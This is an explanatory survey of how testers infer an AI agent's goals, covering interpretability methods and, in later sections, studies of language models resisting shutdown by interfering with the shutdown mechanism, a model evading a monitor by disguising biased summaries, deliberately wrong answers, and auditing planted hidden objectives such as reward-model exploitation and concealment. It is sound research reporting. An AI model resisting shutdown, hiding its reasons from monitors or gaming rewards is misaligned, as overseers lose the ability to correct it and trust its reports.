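It is also unclear which world should supply the divisions for an artificial agent. A coin is a distinct object in the game's software but a few coloured pixels in the image. An agent's goal can also follow a division that is unimportant in its world, or ignore an obvious one. People find "yellow" a more natural property than "having a red component", but "yellow" would have been the wrong description of the goal that some agents learned from training on yellow lines.

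### Whether different learners find the same divisions

The natural abstraction hypothesis tries to connect the world's divisions with those that learners actually use. It proposes that a wide range of learners in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when this has to happen. Two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them by different hidden variables. Alice's variable is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

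1. Mediation: once the variable's value is known, X₁ and X₂ give no further information about each other.
2. Redundancy: either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out the variable's value.

Temperature is roughly like this for two well-separated portions of gas in a container. We can measure it from either portion, and once we know it, learning the exact motions of the molecules in one portion gives us almost no further information about those in the other.

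The theorem states that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, she can calculate it from any variable of Bob's that meets the first condition. Bob's variable must contain everything the two parts of the world have in common, and redundancy means that Alice's variable is one of those things. No weaker condition would guarantee this, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his variable.

The result also holds approximately. For example, suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then 1,000 times more. Knowing the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's exact bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

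But the theorem doesn't rule out grue. It applies only to learners who make the same predictions, and someone who expects emeralds to be green after t predicts differently from someone who expects them to be blue. If the two agreed, each could translate the other's words perfectly, and the theorem would give no reason to favour "green" over "grue". The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide their observations into the same two parts. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist.

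The evidence that learners converge is therefore more important than the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell point out that small children learn words from a handful of examples, so the children must have narrowed down the possible meanings beforehand. They also cite work that found recognisable human concepts inside neural networks, and successful attempts to merge separately trained networks. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives a simple example. Separate training runs of the same network on images of handwritten digits gave each image different internal coordinates, but the distances between images were nearly the same across runs.

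The experiments on agents are less encouraging. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents differed only in their random seeds, yet preferred different objects. Brown and Young's 2026 results suggested that their agents distinguished filled shapes from outlined ones, a distinction missing from the researchers' list. These results don't refute the convergence hypothesis, because two agents can represent the same features and still pursue different ones. Convergence would therefore give testers good grounds for leaving dates off the list of goals, but little help in deciding whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the wall.

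### What the network finds easy to learn

A network's design and training algorithm make some goals easier for it to learn than others, regardless of which goals the tester finds simple. This inductive bias could solve the problem about languages, because the relevant measure of complexity is then how hard a goal is for that network to learn. This difficulty is a fact about the network, so a speaker of the "roin" language would have to accept it too.

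*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post summarising a discussion between Julian and Stefan, suggests how the bias might work. A complicated goal requires particular values for more of the network's parameters, so fewer settings of the network produce it. With three parameters, fixing one leaves a plane of possible settings, but fixing two leaves only a line, so training is more likely to end up on the plane. A network with the dated goal would need everything that "go right" requires, plus ways to detect the date and chase coins.

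The post offers this as a conjecture and reports no experiments of its own. A commenter suggested that the order in which a network learns things might matter more than how many settings produce each goal. Either way, the bias may not match what people find simple. Brown and Young's agents, for example, favoured shape after training on red crosses but colour after training on red diamonds.

The bias also doesn't always exclude goals with odd conditions. The post discusses two experiments by Shah and colleagues. In one, an agent collected apples and also shields, which protected it from monsters. Monsters were always present in the short training runs. In longer test runs, the agent destroyed them all but kept collecting shields it no longer needed. The designers would have preferred "collect shields while there are monsters, and otherwise collect apples", which has the same form as the dated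 rival. The agent seemed to have learned the simpler "collect shields and apples".

In the other experiment, an agent got rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first it chopped whenever it could, but with more training it learned to chop only if more than six trees were left. This policy has a cut-off, as quus does, and a tester who always provided ten trees would never have noticed it. The agent could learn the cut-off because it affected the reward in training, whereas the year in the dated rival never affected the CoinRun agent's reward.

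Langosco and colleagues found a less tidy goal in an agent rewarded for opening chests with keys in a maze. They trained it with twice as many chests as keys and tested it with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". Keys were more frequent than rewards and usually led to them, which may be why the agent learned to value them. Someone ranking possible goals by simplicity would not have put this one first.

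If a tester sets the dated rival goal aside because networks are unlikely to learn it, the choice depends on how the system sorts situations. The system can sort them without having concepts in Gareth Evans's sense. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026), a survey, connects inductive bias with what Goodman called overhypotheses, the background assumptions that let infants generalise from a few examples. An infant or a network can have such a bias without being able to state it.

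The tester still has to infer the inductive bias from networks that people have already trained, so "networks learn undated goals" has a dated rival, "networks trained before 2030 learn undated goals". Appealing to inductive bias therefore doesn't solve Goodman's problem, but it replaces a doubt about one agent's goal with one that applies equally to every prediction in science. It also gives the tester something to look for, because a network that went right unless three monsters were in view would need some internal state that distinguished three monsters from two.

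## Choosing tests by looking inside the network

If a network moves right unless three monsters are in view, its internal state must change when the third monster appears. A tester who found that change would know to run a level with three monsters, without searching through a billion combinations of features. Several methods look for such changes in a network's activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input. If these methods worked without help, testers could choose tests based on the distinctions the network itself makes, and their own concepts would matter much less.

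### Which pixels move the output

A gradient map assumes the least, because the tester chooses only an image and an output. For an output f and an image with pixel values x₁, x₂ and so on, it gives ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as xᵢ changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes this rate for all 12,288 pixel values in a 64-by-64 colour image.

A map like this can separate things that always appear together. The coin touches the end wall on every CoinRun training level, but the two occupy different pixels, so the map can highlight one and not the other before anyone moves the coin. The choice of output matters because the CoinRun agent's critic responded to the wall, but its actor ran through it. People apply concepts at the end, when they identify a bright patch as a wall.

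A gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change. Suppose an output rises with a signal x until x reaches 1 and then stays level, so that f(x) = min(x, 1). At x = 3 the gradient is 0, although removing the signal would lower the output from 1 to 0. The integrated gradients method averages the gradient along the path from 0 to x and multiplies the average by x. Here the gradient is 1 for a third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the signal's score is 3 × ⅓ = 1, which equals the drop in output from removing it.

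Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, used integrated gradients to choose where to intervene in two language models. They gave the models ethically difficult situations to judge, with or without a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered one model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but they found that only 113 of 500 responses openly acknowledged it. They trained a small add-on network to imitate the suggestion's effect by adjusting activations, then scored each adjustment.

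In the other model, many of the highest scores fell on blank space. A four-space indent, for example, scored in the top 5% in 29.5% of its occurrences. Removing adjustments one at a time showed that the scores were informative, with a median correlation between score and effect of 0.58 in one model and 0.68 in the other. Im and colleagues then copied activations between runs of the original models and found that the question and the filler tokens carried a substantial part of the suggestion's influence.

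Few people would have thought of testing the indents, so here looking inside the network did lead to the next test. But the researchers had already chosen the suggestion as the first change to try. The method showed how a known change took effect and could not have identified which change to start with.

### Features found first and named later

A sparse autoencoder starts without any list of features. This second network learns to reproduce the original network's activations through a middle layer in which nearly all units must be zero. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the best-known example, trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest version had 34 million units, with only about 100 active at a time. Just under half seemed to have a recognisable meaning, though Claude did the interpreting. One unit responded to text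 and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model write about the bridge constantly.

Concepts come in after the search, when someone or something names the units. The names can mislead a tester. Other bridges can activate the Golden Gate unit, which raises the same problem of breadth as the mouse's cheese. Another unit is active when the model is being sycophantic. It may mark a habit rather than a goal because, as Chalmers points out, a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy.

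A tester could use an autoencoder on the CoinRun agent by switching off each unit in turn to see which ones change the agent's moves. The tester would then vary in the level whatever normally activates those units. This requires no guess about the goal, but it does require suitable data. If the autoencoder learns only from ordinary levels, where the coin always touches the wall, a single unit for "coin beside wall" is sparser than separate units for the coin and the wall, so training would favor merging the features that the tester needs to separate.

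### The channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues found part of a goal inside a trained agent and used it to redirect the agent. The agent, a network with about 3.5 million parameters, went to the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. Roughly halfway through, the network produces 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze (32,768 activations in all). In 11 of the channels, high values appeared where the cheese was.

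They found the channels "by visual inspection". In plots of one channel for the same maze with the cheese in different places, the high values move with the cheese. So the researchers were already using the concept of cheese before the search, when they decided what to move and what pattern to look for. A channel that tracked dead ends would have looked the same in every plot, so they would have had no reason to pick it out.

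To check what the channels did, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with activations from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. If the channels carried only the cheese's position, the second figure would be close to zero, so they seem to carry something else too.

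Another check on 30 mazes compared them with 11 other channels chosen at random. The table shows the average change in the agent's move probabilities across all open squares.

| Channels replaced | Other maze has its cheese in the same place | Other maze has its cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

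Moving the cheese increased the effect only for the cheese-tracking channels, as expected. But those channels had most of their effect even when the cheese didn't move, and Mini and colleagues concede that the result is somewhat weaker than their hypothesis predicted.

In one experiment, the researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, and the agent often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the shortest path to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this measure averaged 0.647 when they edited the single activation and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

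These are averages per move, so on a ten-move path with a probability of 0.647 at each step, the agent would go straight to the target only about 1.3% of the time. Squares far from the usual route to the corner were harder to target. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must track the cheese as well.

A program could have found channels like these with less human help. Without needing the concept of cheese, it could raise activations in each of the 128 channels in turn and record whether the agent's route shifted towards the matching square. Someone would still have to decide to record the route. A tester who found channel 55 this way would also not yet know what normally activates it. To find out, the tester would have to vary the maze, again choosing which features to vary.

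### Rotated grids, a useless key and a rough map

A probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations. It is linear if it predicts from a weighted sum of the activations. A probe depends on the tester's concepts from the start, because the tester supplies the labels it learns from.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined probes with changes to a model's surroundings. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a grid written out as text and told it to reach a marked square, one move at a time. They reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, swapped the start with the goal, or exchanged rows and columns. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance.

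All four changes preserve the length of the shortest path. A tester who chooses them assumes that left and right, compass direction and absolute position are irrelevant to the goal. The changes also let the tester challenge many rival goals without naming them. An agent following "go right", "head for the top corner" or "stay off the bottom row" would do badly in some reflected or rotated grid. Similarly, a mirror-image CoinRun level would have put the coin at the left end and exposed an agent that only goes right. The tester needs a concept of the intended goal, as in the weaker form of premise 4, but not of its rivals.

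A rival hypothesis about the goal that survives reflection and rotation needs a different test. Rotating the grid wouldn't reveal whether the model tended to pick up keys, for example, because the key would rotate along with everything else. Arghal and colleagues therefore put a key in grids that had no door to unlock. In 17% of 100 runs the model picked up the useless key, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. To design this test, they had to think of an object that the model might treat as a goal, since no symmetry led them to it.

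The researchers trained probes to classify each square as agent, goal, wall, empty or outside the grid. A small nonlinear probe classified about 70% to 76% of squares correctly, compared with 39% for a linear one on 11-by-11 grids. The resulting map was rough and often blurred walls, but its best estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were less than two steps off on average, even in 15-by-15 grids. After the model had written out its reasoning, the probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while the next move became easier to predict from the activations.

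A map like this could help show whether the CoinRun agent recognised a coin on a ledge. On average, 57.9% of the language model's moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a good share of its failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

A probe shows what a classifier can extract from a network, which may differ from what the network uses, and two results give reason for caution here. First, if the model acted on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better than they fit the real grid, but in most conditions they fitted it slightly worse. Allowing several candidate squares for the agent and the goal reversed this, but it also gives any move more chances to count as right. Second, changing the activations in a single layer, at the tokens where the probes had read them, did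 not change what the model did. Only changing all layers at once had an effect, and only at the tokens for the grid or the token just before the answer.

Chalmers describes a case where the two agreed. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read the colour of the tile on each square. When they altered the activations so that a probe read white instead of black, the network chose moves that suited the altered board.

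### Weights that gave nothing away

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a network's goal can be read from its internals. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor nonlinear classifiers did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard attribute this to the many ways networks can implement the same goal. For example, ten units in a hidden layer can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and reordering them changes the list of weights but not the behaviour.

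A network's weights determine everything it does, so running each network on a few examples from both tasks would usually reveal which task it had learned. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the information is missing from the weights, only that the classifiers failed to learn it, and Rajcic and Søgaard allow that their design may be partly to blame. Xu and Rivera, whom they were criticising, had also used activations, which show how a network responds to particular inputs. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using a standard classifier to identify a network's goal from its weights.

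### When any network fits any algorithm

Causal abstraction requires the most from the tester, who writes down an algorithm in advance and then checks whether the network carries it out. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which the network must name the person who receives something. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the right answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task stores whether the giver was named first or second, then picks the other person.

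The test copies the activations that should store this fact from the network's run on one sentence into its run on another sentence where the fact is different. If the network follows the algorithm, it should now give the other name. The score is the share of these swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

The network may spread the fact across many units, so testers first look for a mapping that re-expresses the activations in different coordinates. They normally allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, given four further conditions:

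- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer's activations preserve all the information about the input.
- Some setting of each layer's activations can produce each answer.
- The steps of the algorithm fit into the network's layers in the right order.

The proof works because the mapping itself can perform the algorithm's computation. The activations identify the input, so the mapping can calculate from them whatever the algorithm would have stored. After a swap, the mapping can output activations that produce the required answer.

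The experiments went beyond the theorem. With flexible mappings, untrained language models with random weights got perfect scores on the test even though they couldn't do the task.

This matters for goals because "get the coin" and "go right" produce the same moves on CoinRun's training levels. If the agent's network met the conditions, a tester allowed unlimited mappings could use those levels to find either algorithm inside it. Lewis's invented word F created the same problem for descriptions by making any theory simple. So looking inside a network doesn't automatically remove the ambiguity in its behaviour.

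One reply is to allow only linear mappings. These came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model got better at the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Another reply is to test the mapping on new cases. A flexible mapping scored poorly on sentences with names absent from its training, which is good evidence that it had memorised its examples. A tester can run this check without first deciding how networks store information.

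### Neurons as the network's own vocabulary

The tightest restriction is to use no mapping and study individual neurons. Many researchers had given up on this because neurons seemed to mix unrelated things. In a famous example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. If so, it seemed to mix unrelated things only because researchers described it with the concepts "cat" and "car", much as "colour" was the wrong description for agents that relied on a single colour component.

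Cammarata also reports that design improvements made 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of such a model easy to interpret, whereas researchers had earlier found almost none that were. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) applied the idea to safety work at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. A companion study had found that neurons in language models rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden in the model.

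An auditor who works this way doesn't have to guess the behaviour first, because the neurons that changed suggest what to look for. Concepts come in when the auditor, or another AI model, describes what activates those neurons. This is closer than the maze study to deriving the tests from the network itself. It requires an earlier version of the network for comparison, and nobody has a version of the CoinRun agent that hadn't yet learned to go right but was otherwise the same. Labelled examples still help, since classifiers trained on them usually detected harmful text better than the neurons did, though the neurons generally did better than a keyword search.

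Even if individual neurons are clear, there could be too many to use. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the forum user inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models needed on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work.

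### Whether a goal is an attitude with content

Even a complete list of a network's features might not reveal its goal. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. The system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". And if it represents that some group is unsuccessful, it could believe this, want it or be supposing it for the sake of argument. To find a goal, a tester has to identify both a proposition the system represents and the system's attitude to it.

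Chalmers calls this propositional interpretability. Its long-term aim is a "thought log" that records a system's attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, then the goal of making that move.

This sounds like Davidson's standard but is far easier to meet. A thermostat in a cold room can count as representing that the temperature is 60 degrees and having the goal that it be 70. Chalmers calls these generalised attitudes, and they require neither language nor a mind. If goals are attitudes of this kind, something like the system's-thought thesis could be true even of the CoinRun agent. But having such an attitude doesn't show that a system has concepts by Evans's standard. Chalmers mentions a language model that researchers edited to locate the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It advised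 people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but when told that Rome had a tower and asked for its name, it didn't answer "the Eiffel Tower".

Testers can also look for whether a change inside the network affects the agent's beliefs or its desires. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by taking the network's activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting those for the same maze without it. When they subtracted this vector from the agent's activations, the agent became less likely to go for the cheese and often behaved exactly as if there were none. That looks more like failing to see the cheese than like losing interest in it. They made a similar vector for the top right corner, and suspect that adding it raises the corner's priority. But subtracting the corner vector didn't make the agent avoid the corner, and adding the cheese vector didn't make it keener on cheese, so neither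 vector controls the strength of a desire in both directions.

It is also unclear what the cheese channels represent. Chalmers divides theories of content into those based on what a state correlates with (information) and those based on what it leads the system to do (use). Channel 55 represents where the cheese is on the first kind of theory, but could represent where to go on the second. When an edit sends the agent to an empty square, the agent is either wrong about the cheese or right about its target, and more edits won't show which description is correct, just as more pellets didn't for the frog.

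Using probes to find goals raises a more basic problem. Researchers can train a probe to read the state of an Othello board because they can check the board and label the activations correctly. To train a probe for goals in the same way, they would need networks whose goals they already knew.

Someone could respond by describing only the mechanism, without attributing attitudes to the system. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research in which brain cells in mice tracked progress through a task, which suggests that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. Chalmers accepts that a full account of a system's algorithm might predict everything the system does. But people might be unable to follow such an account, and it could miss general patterns and leave out why the system acted.

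To be useful to a tester, a mechanistic account would have to predict what an agent does in untested surroundings and be much shorter than a copy of the network. "The agent heads for the part of the maze where channel 55 is high" is a promising start, and it doesn't refer to beliefs or desires. But a tester can't use it to predict behavior in a new maze without knowing what makes the channel high. It might be cheese, or any yellow patch of about the right size, which the tester can check by putting a yellow patch in the maze.

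## Testing the motives of language models

To find out whether a maze agent likes yellow, a tester has to draw a new maze. With a language model, the tester can change the situation by rewriting a sentence of the prompt, the text the model responds to. Rival goals are also easier to state, because testers can write "it wants to keep running" or "it wants to finish the job" in ordinary English instead of defining rewards for squares. But testers can try only a few prompts, so they still have to choose which ones.

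### A shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research is a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents. Its staff suspected that language models trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step would pursue a task relentlessly, even when people wanted them to stop. According to *Help keep AI under human control*, Palisade therefore tested whether such models would resist being shut down to keep working on a task.

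In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) report more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. In each trial, a model had to solve a series of simple maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the machine down, so a model that allowed the shutdown would leave its task unfinished. In some trials, the model interfered with the shutdown mechanism and kept working.

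In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the message added that this applied even if the shutdown interrupted the task, and to 2% when the message said that the shutdown instruction should take priority over literally any other.

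Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt. Developers can put standing instructions there, before anything the user writes, so one might expect models to take them more seriously. Even when explicitly told not to interfere, models resisted shutdown at rates as high as 97%.

### Survival, an unfinished task or unclear instructions

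In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind compared two explanations. The models might value their own survival, or they might be unsure whether the user cared more about the maths or the shutdown. The researchers built a similar environment and read the reasoning Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before it acted. When the model failed to comply, it wrote about completing its task or saving its progress. It also often wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real puzzle.

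With no instruction to allow the shutdown, Gemini complied at once in only 7% of 1,000 runs. A plain instruction to allow it raised this to 84%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then told the model that the shutdown took priority over everything else and that it should comply by requesting the next problem as usual, and it did so in all 1,000 runs. Thorstad reports that the clarified wording eliminated resistance in all three models they tried (Gemini, OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini), even when the message added that a more capable system would replace the model. All three also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers.

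There are at least three simple hypotheses here, and the prompts separate them much as the coin and the permeable wall did in CoinRun:

| Prompt | If the model values survival | If it is set on finishing the task | If it is unsure which instruction comes first | What the three models did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown during the task, with a plain instruction to allow it | Resists | Resists | Sometimes resists | Sometimes resisted |
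| The same, but the shutdown explicitly takes priority | Resists | Resists | Complies | Complied |
| The same, and a new system will replace the model | Resists | Resists | Complies | Complied |
| Shutdown after the task | Resists | Complies | Complies | Complied |

Only the third hypothesis fits every row, but the table assumes each motive is strong enough to override a clear order. A model might mildly prefer to keep running, or to finish its task, and still obey. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild preference for self-preservation is possible, but say this environment is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

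Palisade replied that it had never proposed a survival motive. Its explanation was something like a drive to complete the task, and one of its researchers said that Nanda largely agreed. The tests that threatened the model with replacement therefore addressed a hypothesis Palisade didn't hold.

The two sides still disagreed about whether clear instructions remove the behaviour. Palisade noted that its strongest wording hadn't removed it from every model. Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran Palisade's clarified prompts in their environment and found them less effective than their own prompts, but they didn't test Grok 4, which resisted most in Thorstad's figures. Palisade also counted a run as resistance only if the model interfered with the shutdown, whereas the DeepMind team counted anything other than immediate compliance. This broader definition makes the DeepMind result of zero more impressive,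 at least for the models it covers.

BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a small independent replication with o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's system prompt, compared with the 23.4% Palisade had found, and in none of 100 runs with prompts modelled on DeepMind's. A hundred runs without resistance are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

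Each team's hypotheses largely determined which prompts it tried. Palisade was thinking about unfinished tasks, so it interrupted one. The DeepMind team was considering survival as a motive, so it threatened the model with replacement. It also considered that the instructions might be ambiguous, so it spelled out their order of priority. Someone who suspected that the models were treating the test as a game might have started by making the shutdown message more realistic.

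The result about the system prompt is an exception. None of the three hypotheses predicts that moving the instruction there would make it less effective, and if the models were only unsure about priorities, the move should probably have helped. Schlatter and colleagues didn't need a guess about the goal to find this effect. They could find it just by varying the position of a sentence, a feature of almost any prompt, though they still had to divide prompts into kinds.

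Thorstad doubts that the study shows much about resistance in general. It covers a single task in which nothing serious was at stake, and the results for most of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. How often a model resisted depended on the instruction's position, which weakens that last point. Palisade Research itself says that behavioural research mostly produces existence proofs, which show that a model can behave in some way under some conditions. The value of an existence proof depends on how many prompts someone tried before finding one that worked.

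### A habit or a plan to deceive

A hypothesis about deception is harder to test because it concerns beliefs as well as goals. A model that gives a false answer may be mistaken, may be following a trained habit, or may want someone to believe it. Smith and colleagues argue that calling a false answer strategic deception is partly a claim about what the model would have done in other situations, so testers have to try some of those situations.

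Smith and colleagues adapt distinctions from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone, and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but does so by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think, and would play differently if they had different beliefs about that opponent. Smith and colleagues count only the poker player's behaviour as strategic.

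Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model approved or rejected applicants based on the summaries. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have been planning to conceal its bias, or it may only have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues expect that it was only a habit, because the task was so narrow, but say that confirming this would take further investigation.

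A tester could tell the model that nobody will check the summaries. A model that had been hiding its reasons might now mention nationality openly, while one acting from habit would probably write as before. It would be hard to devise this test without both explanations in mind. The result would also be unclear if the model couldn't use the information, the same problem as with a CoinRun agent that may not recognise the coin.

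Choosing tests is easier with animals because their likely motives are known beforehand. Smith and colleagues mention feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating as reasonable guesses in most situations. Someone who knows what an animal wants and sees what it does can often work out what it believes. Tolman could assume that a hungry rat wanted food, so he only had to find out what it had learned about where the food was. With a language model, the tester is usually unsure about both its goals and its beliefs, and many combinations of the two would explain the same answer.

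Sometimes a model's own output helps explain its behavior. In one test, a user asks a multiple-choice question, says that the right answer would help with making a weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then announced that it was trying to obstruct the user. The wrong letter alone might suggest that the model was deceiving the user for a good cause, but with the announcement, it had apparently looked for a compromise between refusing and following the format instruction. It may also have been trying to deceive the user but been unable to stop itself from adding a disclaimer.

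### Looking for a planted goal

Researchers can test how well people discover an unfamiliar goal by training a model to have one and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues reported such a test, which Anthropic ran with four teams. The researchers had trained the model to exploit flaws in the scores given by a reward model, a program often used in training to score a language model's answers in place of a human judge. They had also trained it to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

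So people can find a strange goal that nobody has described to them. The teams' success shows that the right hypothesis doesn't have to be among those considered at the start, but not that they worked without hypotheses, since they were free to form and discard as many as they liked.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic researchers describe an automated investigator that played the same game. It could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools for looking inside the network. It succeeded in 13% of attempts and tended to stick to its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Ten independent runs would include at least one success about 75% of the time, so a pooled investigation can also fail by not recognising the right answer among the wrong ones.

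The AuditBench study is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods of planting each behaviour and two of training the model not to confess, giving 56 models in all. An automated investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

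Sheshadri and colleagues then varied the help that the investigator received. In one version, it could read reports from another program, Petri, which had tested the model in scenarios based on 106 prewritten instructions. Many of these scenarios gave the model an opportunity for serious sabotage. The overall success rate fell to 30.9%, but the effect depended on the behaviour:

| Planted behaviour | Found by conversation alone | Found with the Petri reports |
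|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholding information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

Investigators that read the reports questioned the model about a third as often as those without them. In half of these runs, they used the questions to check hypotheses suggested by the reports, and so by someone else's choice of scenarios. One was self-preservation, which investigators without the reports almost never raised.

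The most successful tools used a second AI model to write varied prompts, and the best of them raised the success rate to 58.0%. Varied prompts helped more than the preset scenarios, but most of the gain came from models trained on descriptions of their behaviour. The hardest models to investigate were trained on example conversations and then given the stronger training against confessing. No tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points for these models.

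Investigators sometimes found the hypothesis in the target model's own output. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. To discover this, an investigator had to think of claiming to work there, and few did. But when a tool got the model to write the user's side of a conversation, the model wrote users who said they were from Anthropic. Investigators then compared how it treated people from different companies and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the method used to plant it.

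In other cases, investigators had the evidence but didn't think of the right hypothesis. One model wrote programs that contained the expected answers to particular tests instead of solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming contests, which was a good clue, but investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Reports about another model described its growing enthusiasm during a conversation, which investigators mistook for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis against the evidence is easy, but finding the right one among so many is hard.

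Nobody seems to have directly compared investigators who were given a hint about the goal with investigators who weren't, but the benchmark allows a rough comparison. To confirm that the planting had worked, Sheshadri and colleagues used a program that was given each planted behaviour and wrote 50 scenarios to bring it out. Every model showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original model did. Tests written with knowledge of the behaviour therefore found signs of it in every model, while investigators without that knowledge identified it in 35.5% of runs. Producing a behaviour is easier than naming it, so the two measures aren't equivalent, but the gap suggests that a correct guess helps a great deal.

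### Guessing the behaviour but not the situation

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose a test for auditors who suspect a behaviour but don't know when it appears. They briefly train the model on blatant examples of the behaviour, changing only a small random share of the adjustable parameters. If the behaviour was already in the model, it should spread to ordinary situations faster than in a model that never had it.

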